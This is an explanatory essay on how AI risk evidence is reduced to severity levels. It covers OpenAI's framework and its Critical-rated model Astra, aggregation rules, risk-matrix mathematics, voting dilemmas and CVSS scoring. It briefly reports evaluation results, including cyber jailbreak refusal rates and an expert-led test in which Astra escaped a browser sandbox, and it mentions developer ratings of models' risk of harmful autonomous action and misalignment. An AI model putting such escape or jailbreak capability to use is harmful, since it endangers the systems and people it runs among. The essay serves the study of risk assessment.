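# Reducing AI risk evidence to severity levels: what the levels hide and how they can be gamed

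## Severity levels and the evidence behind them

A severity level is one of a few ordered labels, such as Low, Medium, High and Critical, for how serious a risk or flaw is. Software companies use severity levels to decide which bugs to fix first, and hospitals use them to sort harms to patients. Developers of advanced AI adopted them more recently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its first policy linking levels of dangerous ability to safeguards in December 2023. In each field, people generally reduce several kinds of evidence about a system to one label, and other people, most of whom will never see the evidence, act on the label.

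OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to hold back a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Critical level stayed theoretical until 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. The company tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the level on 1 September. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) brought the news to insurance adjusters, who could understand that a model had reached a severity threshold without knowing how to escape a browser's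 sandbox.

In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an Oxford workshop, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that risk tiers (levels for a whole model or system, with safeguards attached) force managers to decide in advance which risks are unacceptable and what they will do about them. They call who sets the levels a political question, which AI companies are settling by default.

### Evidence without a common unit

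The easiest evidence to get about an AI model comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that usually yield a percentage. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model and describe what they managed. An uplift trial compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. The difference is the model's uplift, or how much it improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the tools they already have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry overview, treats benchmarks as quick but incomplete, and red-teaming and uplift studies as slower but better evidence of real risk. Because results from red-teaming and uplift studies apply to one model and go out of date quickly, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out, the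 best available evidence may well be about an older model.

Developers also draw on staff judgement, incidents and tests of safeguards. Staff judgement matters more when tests stop detecting improvements. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic described an unreleased model as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, while admitting that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability. For incidents, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) looks at real cases of misuse and tries to estimate how much the AI added to an attacker's speed, scale and depth, which are three different quantities.

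The results for Astra show how hard it is to combine different kinds of evidence. OpenAI reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, the company built a second test from 20 newer flaws, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. In an expert-led assessment, the model built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model.

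Two of those results are percentages, but a high percentage is alarming on ExploitBench and reassuring in the jailbreak tests. The browser attack result is not a number. Nobody knows how large an increase in the refusal rate would make up for one sandbox escape, and more testing would not settle it, because the evidence doesn't show how to weigh one against the other.

A severity scale can specify which amounts of different kinds of harm count as equally severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level scale on which level 3, "Substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties, a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, or a privacy breach affecting up to a million people. These ranges give raters concrete criteria, but they also put one casualty in the same category as 99 casualties or a $1 million loss. Those are value judgements,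 made before anyone has looked at a model.

### Which arithmetic the numbers allow

Severity levels often come with numbers, which people are tempted to add up. The classic warning against this comes from the Harvard psychologist Stevens, whose 1946 paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* sorts scales by how much their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

On a nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, the numbers only name things, so they can be swapped freely. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers can be changed in any way that keeps their order. One can take a median (the middle value) of ordinal data, but an average depends on the distances between values, which the scale does not contain. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. Its values can be converted by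 multiplying by a constant and adding another, x′ = ax + b, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Averages and standard deviations are meaningful here, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or a count of objects, has a true zero, so only the unit can change, x′ = ax, and one value can meaningfully be called twice another.

Severity levels are ordinal, so which product has the worse average can depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. If Low to Critical are numbered 1 to 4, Product A, with two High findings, averages 3. Product B, with one Low and one Critical, averages 2.5, so A looks worse. Numbering the levels 1, 2, 3 and 10 preserves their order, but A still averages 3 while B now averages 5.5, so B looks worse. The highest finding, the lowest, and the median of an odd number of findings keep the same label under both numberings, because each is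 a single finding chosen by rank.

A benchmark score, by contrast, is a count of correct answers, so a score of 80 is twice a score of 40. The score is a ratio scale for correct answers but not for harm, so doubling it doesn't mean the model is twice as dangerous.

Stevens allowed averages of ordinal data a "pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject his whole scheme as a guide to practice. But the pragmatic defence requires steps of roughly similar size, and severity steps can be very unequal. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) gives five severity categories values that rise tenfold at each step,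 from 10 to 100,000. Averaging the category numbers 1 and 5 gives category 3, worth 1,000, while averaging their values gives about 50,000, which is fifty times as much.

### Rules for combining findings

An aggregation rule turns several findings into one level. The simplest rule is to take the highest score. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) applies it to chatbots' answers to patients, on a scale where advice to "stop your insulin" scores 5 and advice to try a saline rinse scores 1. An answer's overall level is its highest score in any category because, in the paper's words, severity is "ordinal, not additive". A separate count shows how many categories of harm were found.

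OpenAI's Critical level for cyber ability works in a similar way. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. The level would be much harder to reach if a model had to meet both conditions, because requiring every condition amounts to taking the lowest score.

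Sums and averages let low scores offset high ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for AI agents that companies build for themselves, scores up to twelve dimensions from 1 to 3 and averages those that apply. An agent with eleven 1s and a single 3 averages 1.17, barely above the minimum. The scheme therefore also uses the highest single score when setting the final tier, which seems sensible because the average alone is not enough.

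A lookup table sets the level for each combination of inputs in advance. The best-known kind is the risk matrix, in which a likelihood category determines the row, a consequence category determines the column, and the cell where they meet gives the level. A committee can also decide the level by judgement. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the safeguards. A committee can notice that a benchmark has leaked into the training data, while a formula can account for this only if someone thought of it in advance. However, an outsider cannot repeat a committee's deliberations to check the result.

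Suppose a model scores 4 on a knowledge test, 1 in an uplift trial and 2 in expert red-teaming, all on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Aggregation rule | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 4 | 4 |
| Average, half the weight on the knowledge test | 2.75 | 3 |
| Plain average | 2.33 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Average, half the weight on the uplift trial | 2.0 | 2 |
| Every condition required | 1 | 1 |

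The same three findings can produce any level on the scale, and a committee could defend any of them too.

Which level is right depends on why the findings disagree. The model may be able to provide textbook knowledge but not the laboratory skill that amateurs lack. In that case, level 4 is a false alarm. Alternatively, the trial participants may have used the model badly, or the evaluators may have done too little elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the 1 is such a lower bound, it is the least trustworthy of the three numbers, yet it determines the level under the rule that requires every condition.

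The Frontier Model Forum describes testing in stages. Developers can use quick comparisons to clear models that are plainly weaker than ones already judged safe, and keep the more demanding tests for the rest. A score of 4 on the knowledge test then leads to further testing, and developers assign the severity level only after the later results are in. This seems better than any formula in the table, as long as the last test in the sequence is good.

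All these rules assume that a 4 on the knowledge test is worse than a 2 from the red team, but different people set the cut-offs for the two scales. If the red team had set its cut-offs lower, the same discoveries might have counted as a 4. The median is also vulnerable to this problem, although it is safe when everyone renumbers a single scale together.

### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Risk combines severity with likelihood. Vatanpour and colleagues illustrate the difference with infections that blood transfusions can carry, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. They put the severity of HIV at 100,000 and its frequency among donors at one in a million, for a risk of 0.1. Epstein-Barr virus had a severity of only 100 but was present in 90% of donors, for a risk of 90. The severity values are judgements, so the exact ratio deserves little trust,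 but ranking the two infections by severity alone would reverse the order of their risks.

Some AI assessments rate severity and likelihood separately. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rates impact from 0 to 3 on the assumption that an attack succeeds, then works out the attack's feasibility from evidence about the controls in a project's code. Others give more weight to one of the two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its handling of severe and probable risks because the developer's policy implicitly favoured severe harms and did nothing comparable for probable ones.

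The levels in OpenAI's framework measure what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September 2026 while still rating it Critical. It had concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, but the rating stayed the same because safeguards do not change what the underlying model can do. "Critical" therefore does not describe the danger left after safeguards. Caputo and colleagues prefer to define tiers by expected harm, so that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance not. They concede that for some risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, nobody can yet produce such estimates with tolerable error.

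### What a single label leaves out

The most obvious information lost in a single severity level is the profile, the pattern of high and low findings. Three findings on a four-level scale can form 64 profiles. Under the highest-score rule, 37 of them become level 4, ranging from a model that fails one test badly to a model that fails all three. Taking the median also hides differences, since 4-1-2 and 2-2-2 both have a median of 2. Profiles matter for AI in particular because a model's abilities tend to be uneven, and someone who sees only the level cannot tell which safeguard would help.

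A severity level also hides how certain the developer is that a model has reached it. OpenAI first moved Astra to Critical as a precaution, because the evidence could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Three and a half weeks later, the company believed that Astra had reached it, but "handle as Critical" covers both cases.

Anthropic rates the risk that its models will take harmful actions of their own accord. In February 2026 it rated this risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. In April it rated the risk "very low, but higher than" before for Claude Mythos Preview, so the label was still "very low" although the risk had risen. In August Anthropic changed the rating to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating but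 changed it to reflect uncertainty. Someone who tracked only the labels would have missed the increase in April and might have thought that Anthropic's estimate of the risk rose in August, when the company had become less certain of it.

It is even harder to tell from a label whether evaluators disagreed. Anthropic's February report also rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. METR, an independent evaluator with access to some unpublished material, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support that rating. Agreement on a level can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted "low" as the rating for misalignment in August but rejected several of the claims behind it, including that Anthropic had considered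 enough kinds of threat.

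## What mathematics shows about risk matrices and ordinal scores

A risk matrix combines only two findings, a likelihood category and a consequence category, so it is simple enough to prove things about. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) worked out when the levels in a matrix agree with the size of the risks they represent. Full agreement is impossible, and requiring even modest agreement determines most of the levels in the table.

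### Cox's three conditions

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the argument step by step. Cox measures likelihood and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and defines risk as their product, so a harm with a likelihood of 0.5 and a severity of 0.4 has a risk of 0.2. Green marks the lowest risk level, red the highest, and yellow anything in between.

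The condition he calls weak consistency requires every point in a red cell to have a higher risk than every point in a green cell. It doesn't restrict yellow cells. Hardly anyone would want a matrix that fails this condition, yet it rules out many matrices because a red cell can never share an edge with a green one.

For example, suppose a green cell and the red cell to its right meet at a severity of ⅔, and both cover likelihoods from ⅔ to 1. A harm with severity 0.65 and likelihood 0.95 falls in the green cell and has a risk of 0.62. A harm with severity 0.70 and likelihood 0.70 falls in the red cell, although its risk is only 0.49. Moving the boundary doesn't help, because cell edges are vertical or horizontal, while a line of equal risk slopes downwards as higher severity is offset by lower likelihood. The line therefore cuts across any shared edge, leaving part of the green cell above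 it and part of the red cell below.

A weakly consistent matrix also cannot have red cells in the left column or the bottom row. Cells there extend to zero on one axis, so they include harms with less risk than some in the green corner cell. The matrix needs at least three colours, because red and green cells cannot touch, and in a matrix with only those two colours some would.

Cox's next condition, betweenness, says that a harm should not go straight from green to red when it becomes slightly more likely and slightly more severe. Formally, any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of another colour. No two-by-two table can satisfy this, because a line through the centre of the table goes directly from the green bottom-left cell to the red top-right one.

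Ideally, harms of equal risk would also get the same colour, but no table achieves this, again because lines of equal risk do not follow the edges of cells. Cox's third condition, consistent colouring, therefore applies this ideal only to the extremes. A cell is red if its risks reach as high as those in other red cells and none is as low as those in any green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image. A cell may be yellow only if it lies between red and green cells or if its risks overlap with both.

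By Cox's theorem, a matrix that meets all three conditions has only green cells in its left column and bottom row, and no red cells in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom. With three colours and equal cells, only one three-by-three matrix meets the conditions. The numbers show the range of risk in each cell.

| | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
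| Likelihood ⅔ to 1 | Green (0–0.33) | Yellow (0.22–0.67) | Red (0.44–1) |
| Likelihood ⅓ to ⅔ | Green (0–0.22) | Yellow (0.11–0.44) | Yellow (0.22–0.67) |
| Likelihood 0 to ⅓ | Green (0–0.11) | Green (0–0.22) | Green (0–0.33) |

Together, the conditions require the top-left cell to be green. Its risks go no higher than 0.33 and the red cell's start at 0.44, so the two ranges don't overlap and the top-left cell can't be yellow. Four-by-four tables also have only one permitted colouring, with seven green cells, five yellow cells and a block of four red cells in the top right corner.

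In the bottom-right cell, a harm of the greatest possible severity with a 30% likelihood has a risk of 0.3 and gets the lowest level. Few people responsible for safety would accept that, and the obvious remedy is to set the lowest likelihood cut-off much lower than ⅓.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) does this for weather warnings. In its example for heavy rain in Sydney, the bottom row covers likelihoods under 10%. It too gives the lowest level to the whole left column and bottom row, but for a practical reason. Severe weather is always at least "unlikely", so a yellow cell in the bottom row would, taken literally, mean a permanent yellow warning. The table therefore gives no warning even for a 9% chance of extreme rain. That may be tolerable for rain, but the cut-off would need to be far lower for a harm that could kill thousands of people.

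The exact pattern in the table depends on defining risk as likelihood times severity, which treats a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to 10 certain deaths. Many people would reject that definition. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that risk also depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, and that colours chosen by anyone else are meaningless. This objection undermines the exact pattern, but matrices have the same problem under other definitions, because the ban on red touching green holds for any smooth measure of risk that rises with both likelihood and severity.

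### Wide levels and reversed ranks

Range compression means giving the same label to risks of very different sizes. Green in the table above covers everything from zero to 0.33. When Vatanpour and colleagues placed twelve blood infections in a matrix, the largest risk in the "low" level was 1,000 times the smallest.

According to Cox, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. In the three-by-three table, the risks of yellow harms overlap with those of both red and green harms, so the order is certain only when one harm is red and the other green. If harms are spread evenly across the table, the chance of drawing such a pair is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or about 12%. In the four-by-four table it is about 22%, and these are the best-behaved tables available. The matrix will put more pairs than this in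 the right order, since most yellow harms have a higher risk than most green ones, but the user can't tell which pairs those are. For two harms of the same colour, the user can only guess.

Sometimes the smaller of two risks gets the higher label, which is called a rank reversal. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox that uses a matrix from an American military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, but the matrix rates the one-ounce leak as medium risk, because each spill has negligible severity, and the ten-pound leak as high risk. Over a week, the one-ounce leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the other.

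The way an analyst divides up a hazard can also reverse the order in which risks are ranked. Taggart and Wilke compare two forecasts under a scheme that rates moderate, severe and extreme weather separately. The first gives each category a 9% chance, which is below the 10% cut-off, so there is no warning. The second gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse, which produces a yellow warning. Yet the chance of at least moderate weather is 27% in the first forecast, compared with 11% in the second.

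Their solution is nested categories, namely "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster rates the likelihood of each, and the highest resulting level becomes the warning. The first forecast then has a 27% chance in the "moderate or worse" column and gets at least a yellow warning. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes a similar problem, "accident splitting", in which analysts define one safety issue as several accidents and each appears to carry a lower risk. Nesting solves the problem for outcomes that differ only in degree, such as amounts of rain, but it can't help with parts that differ in kind, such as a model's chemical and cyber abilities, because neither is a worse version of the other.

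### When severe harms are rare

The worst case for a matrix arises when severe harms are rare and minor harms common. Take a two-by-two table that divides both frequency and severity at 0.5. Harms low on both scales are low risk, harms high on both are high risk, and the other two cells are medium. Now suppose that every harm lies on the line

frequency = 0.75 − severity.

A harm is low on both scales, and so rated low, only if its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5. Its risk, severity × (0.75 − severity), is just over 0.125 near either end of that range and peaks at about 0.141 in the middle, where severity and frequency are both 0.375. All other harms on the line are rated medium, with risks from 0 to 0.125. Every harm rated low therefore has a larger risk than every harm rated medium. For instance, a harm with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 and is rated low, while one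 with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 has a risk of 0.035 and is rated medium.

If harms are spread evenly along the line, a third are labelled low and two thirds medium. Two random harms get different labels in four cases out of nine, and the matrix then always orders them wrongly. In the other five cases the labels match, so the user has to toss a coin. Overall, the user picks the larger risk about 28% of the time, which Cox calls "worse than useless" because tossing a coin for every pair would be right 50% of the time.

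Any constant between 0.5 and 1, not just 0.75, produces the same total reversal. For harms along such a line, the product is largest when severity and frequency are equal, and the table puts those balanced harms in the low cell.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect a negative relationship between severity and frequency to be common, because people work hard to make the most serious hazards rare. In their data on real infections, the rank correlation between the two was −0.81. The matrix still ordered these infections fairly sensibly, and every infection labelled medium had a higher risk than every infection labelled low. To produce a reversal, the researchers had to fit a curve to the data and generate four additional hazards from it. Two of these were labelled medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was labelled low.

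So real data can satisfy Cox's condition on correlation without producing his worst case. The infections had measured frequencies, which few AI harms have. AI harms plausibly follow the same pattern, with many minor errors and very few catastrophes, but without frequencies nobody can check whether a matrix has reversed their ranking.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), looked for these flaws in practice. They searched a library of petroleum engineering papers and found 407 published since 2000 that mentioned risk matrices. They kept those that recommended matrices as a best practice and showed one in use, then dropped papers that repeated the same example, which left 30. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules.

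Their main example comes from a published matrix for drilling a well, which scores both likelihood and cost from 1 to 6. The usual practice is to multiply the two scores and deal with the risk with the highest product first. Five of the 30 papers number the scales in the opposite direction, so that 1 is the worst category and the lowest product comes first. The last column gives the expected loss, which is the likelihood multiplied by a representative dollar cost for the category.

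| Outcome | Likelihood | Cost | Product, 6 = worst | Product, 1 = worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (2nd) | $1.2 million (3rd) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (3rd) | $1.25 million (2nd) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (1st) | $2.5 million (1st) |

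Under the usual numbering, a blowout is the last priority, and the whole ranking is the exact reverse of the order by expected loss. Reversing the numbering makes a blowout the first priority, though nothing about the well has changed. The assumed loss of $50 million may also be too low for a blowout. The top cost category begins at $20 million and has no upper limit, so it includes losses on the scale of BP's Macondo blowout, which Thomas and colleagues put at $50 billion.

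The cut-offs between categories also affect how risks rank. Thomas and colleagues made each cost category a fixed multiple of the one below it and then varied the multiple. When 1 was the worst score, raising the multiple from 3.0 to 3.4 moved the blowout from last place to first. They found no established rule for choosing the cut-offs, and many engineers use the ones in their company's manual.

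Another measure, the lie factor, compares how much a quantity grows with how much its score grows. Moving from the third cost category in the drilling matrix to the fourth raises the typical cost by 380% but the score by 33%, a lie factor of 11.4. In one of the surveyed papers, the average lie factor for likelihood was 5,935. The papers also defined the same words differently. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another.

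Thomas and colleagues chose papers that recommend matrices, so their survey can't show how the tool performs when more sceptical people use it. They also show that the rankings are arbitrary, but not that companies lost money or lives by following them. However, they found no published study in which matrices improved decisions, and it seems reasonable to expect that evidence from people who call the method a best practice.

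### Why the sum depends on the numbering

Risk matrices usually multiply scores, but schemes with many findings often add them. Unlike multiplication, addition gives the same ranking when the scale is reversed, but like averaging, it depends on the numbers assigned to the levels.

Suppose two systems each have two findings on a four-level severity scale. System A's are rated 4 and 1, and system B's are both rated 2. A has the higher, and so worse, total, 5 to 4. Relabeling the levels 1, 5, 6 and 7 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4 keeps their order, but A then totals 7 + 1 = 8 and B totals 5 + 5 = 10, so B now has the worse total.

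With the original numbers, going from level 2 to level 4 counts twice as much as going from level 1 to level 2. The new numbers make the first step four times as large as each of the others. Which set is better depends on the harms, for example on whether the big change comes when a model first becomes somewhat useful to an attacker or when it can act alone.

Two findings on a four-level scale can form ten combinations if their order doesn't matter, which make 45 pairs to compare. In 40 of those pairs, one system's higher and lower findings are each at least as bad as the other's, so its total is higher under any numbering that gives worse levels higher numbers. In the remaining five, as with A and B, one system has the worse high finding but also the milder low finding, so the result depends on the numbering. People most need help with these five, since they can see without a formula that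 4 and 3 is worse than 3 and 2.

Analysts also number the same five labels in different ways. Krisper lists several, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If system A has one finding at the fourth level and one at the lowest, and system B has two at the third, A's total is lower than B's under the first numbering (5 to 6) but higher under the second (9 to 8).

Weights add another arbitrary choice. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix whose cell scores equal 0.4 times the likelihood score plus 0.6 times the consequence score, with no reason given for the weights. An almost certain but negligible event scores 2.6, and a catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8. Swapping the weights would reverse their order, with the negligible event at 3.4 and the catastrophe at 2.2.

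The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, also turns ordered answers into numbers and combines them, though with a more complicated formula.

### Three reviewers and two conditions

A committee can avoid adding scores by voting on whether a model meets the definition of a level. This leads to a different problem, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the discursive dilemma.

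Suppose a model reaches a level only if it can find unknown software flaws and can exploit them without human help. Three reviewers look at the same evidence and vote.

| | Finds unknown flaws | Exploits them without help | Reaches the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent. But a majority thinks the model can find the flaws, a majority thinks it can exploit them, and a majority thinks it doesn't reach the level, which is defined as doing both. The model therefore reaches the level if the chair asks for votes on the two conditions and applies the definition, but not if the chair asks for votes on the level itself.

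The reverse can also happen when either ability is enough for the level. One reviewer may accept that the model has only the first ability, another that it has only the second, and the third that it has neither. A majority then rejects each ability, but two of the three reviewers conclude that the model reaches the level.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group has to judge each of two statements and also whether both are true. No rule can guarantee consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, counts all members equally, and settles every statement by the same method, using only the votes on that statement.

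The group has to give something up, and in practice it usually stops treating all the statements alike. Voting on the conditions and deriving the level from them gives outsiders reasons they can check against the definition. Voting on the level directly respects each reviewer's overall conclusion, but it can leave the committee with no shared reasons to publish. For safety levels, voting on the conditions seems better to me as a rule, but only because its reasons are open to challenge. It is not always more cautious, since in the either-or case it gives the lower level. When the two procedures give different levels, a developer who has already seen the votes can choose the level by choosing the procedure.

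### How far the defences succeed

One reply to Cox is to change the axes. Vatanpour and colleagues report a proposal by Levine to use logarithmic scales, on which each category covers the same multiple, such as a tenfold range. This gives addition a justification it otherwise lacks, because

log(likelihood × severity) = log(likelihood) + log(severity).

If every row and column covers a tenfold range, the row number plus the column number gives the risk's rough order of magnitude. Rare catastrophes also don't have to be green in such a matrix, because Cox's argument that the left column and bottom row must be green relies on axes that reach zero, and these axes start above zero.

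Logarithmic axes only partly solve the problem. A single cell still covers a hundredfold range of risk, because it spans a factor of ten on each axis. Cells whose sums differ by one overlap, so the lower-ranked risk can still be the larger one. This cannot happen when the sums differ by two or more. A level that groups several sums covers an even wider range. The matrix for blood infections already had logarithmic axes, yet its "low" level spanned a thousandfold range.

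Car makers use a version of this method. In the safety standard Krisper describes, engineers rank severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales and add the ranks to find the level of safety requirements. The arithmetic is defensible, but the categories are vague. One exposure rank is for situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, and the next is for those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. Choosing the lower rank in a borderline case can reduce the requirements from the top level to the one below, which by Krisper's account halves the development effort. Logarithmic scales also require estimates to at least the nearest factor of ten, and nobody has an estimate that precise for loss of control over an AI system.

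Other defenders say that critics expect too much of risk matrices. Talbot (2017), a risk consultant who has helped build software for making matrices, values them in *What's right with risk matrices?* for prompting discussion and presenting information quickly. He thinks they should inform decisions rather than determine them, and that it hardly matters whether a risk ranks third or fourth if it needs attention anyway. He also wants precise definitions of each risk and category, which would remove some of the confusion over words like "frequent".

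Much of this is fair. Thomas and colleagues concede that any method that gets people talking about risks may be better than nothing, and Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices if they "inform, but not drive" decisions. But the reply about third and fourth place doesn't apply to a blowout that moves from last to first in the ranking. Talbot is also wrong to say that adding and multiplying the scores give the same practical priorities, because scores of 1 and 5 have a higher sum than 2 and 3 but a lower product.

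The defence also depends on how the label is used after the discussion. In a workshop, someone can point out that a label looks wrong. But when a label automatically triggers safeguards or a delay, as in OpenAI's framework, it drives the decision. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when engineers at a presentation of the oil industry survey defended matrices as good communication tools, Bratvold replied that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation".

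The defence of ordinal scores best suited to AI is that many harms have no common unit. The UK Ministry of Defence allows a matrix to cover different kinds of impact only if analysts can convert them into a common unit, such as money. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that for AI the numbers used for such conversions are often arbitrary. People may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. The paper's method therefore requires only that harms be ranked by severity.

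The researchers applied the method to 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. Each annotation recorded the kind of harm and the group affected. They ranked nine groups from least to most severe, with artists at the bottom and the general public at the top. For each kind of harm, they plotted the cumulative share of cases against group rank and used the area under the curve as the score. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms lowest, at 0.51.

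Vei and colleagues say that the score depends only on the order of the groups. The formula does not bear this out. With nine ranks, the area under the curve works out as

score = (average rank − ½) / 9.

This averages ordinal ranks as if they were equally spaced, which the method is meant to avoid. A kind of harm split equally between ranks 4 and 1 would score higher than one entirely at rank 2, and the relabelling that reversed the order of systems A and B would reverse this order too.

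The robustness tests do not address the problem, because every test kept the ranks evenly spaced. Vei and colleagues swapped neighbouring groups in the order up to five times and found that the ranking of harms barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. But with larger changes to the order, the score for political and economic harms could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. The order is also a strong value judgement, because it ranks who suffers a harm and not how badly they suffer, so an injured worker counts for less than an inconvenienced member of the public.

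Despite these objections to scores, an analyst can still use ordinal ratings to compare two kinds of harm by calculating, for each severity level, the share of cases that are at least that severe. If one kind has the larger share at every level above the lowest, it is worse under any numbering that preserves the order. If each kind has the larger share at some levels, the order alone can't determine which is worse, and a single score doesn't show this.

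## How CVSS turns answers into a severity band

To rate a software flaw with CVSS version 3.1, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and the score determines which of five severity bands the flaw falls into. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security response teams and owns CVSS, released version 3.1 in 2019. Version 4.0, which works quite differently, followed in 2023.

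### The formula in version 3.1

Four questions cover how easy the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something, such as install a program. Three more cover the damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps running). The last question, scope, is whether the damage crosses a security boundary into other parts of the system. Each answer has a numerical weight, except the answer on scope.

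| Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (one answer each) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Scope | Unchanged or changed (decides which formula applies) |

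If the scope is unchanged, the calculation is

combined damage = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

impact = 6.42 × combined damage

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction.

The base score is impact plus exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw that does no damage scores 0. In the first line, each further kind of damage adds less to the result. One total loss gives 0.56, two give 0.806 and three give 0.915.

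Suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw at will, without an account or a user's help, and the flaw causes total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its impact is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum, 9.76, rounds up to 9.8, which is rated Critical. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists this as the most common set of answers in the US National Vulnerability Database, given for 9,979 of the 73,446 flaws scored under version 3.1 by January 2021.

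If the attacker first needs an ordinary user account, "privileges required" changes from none to low. The value 0.62 then replaces one of the 0.85s, and exploitability drops to 2.84. The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to a score of 8.8, so the flaw is rated High.

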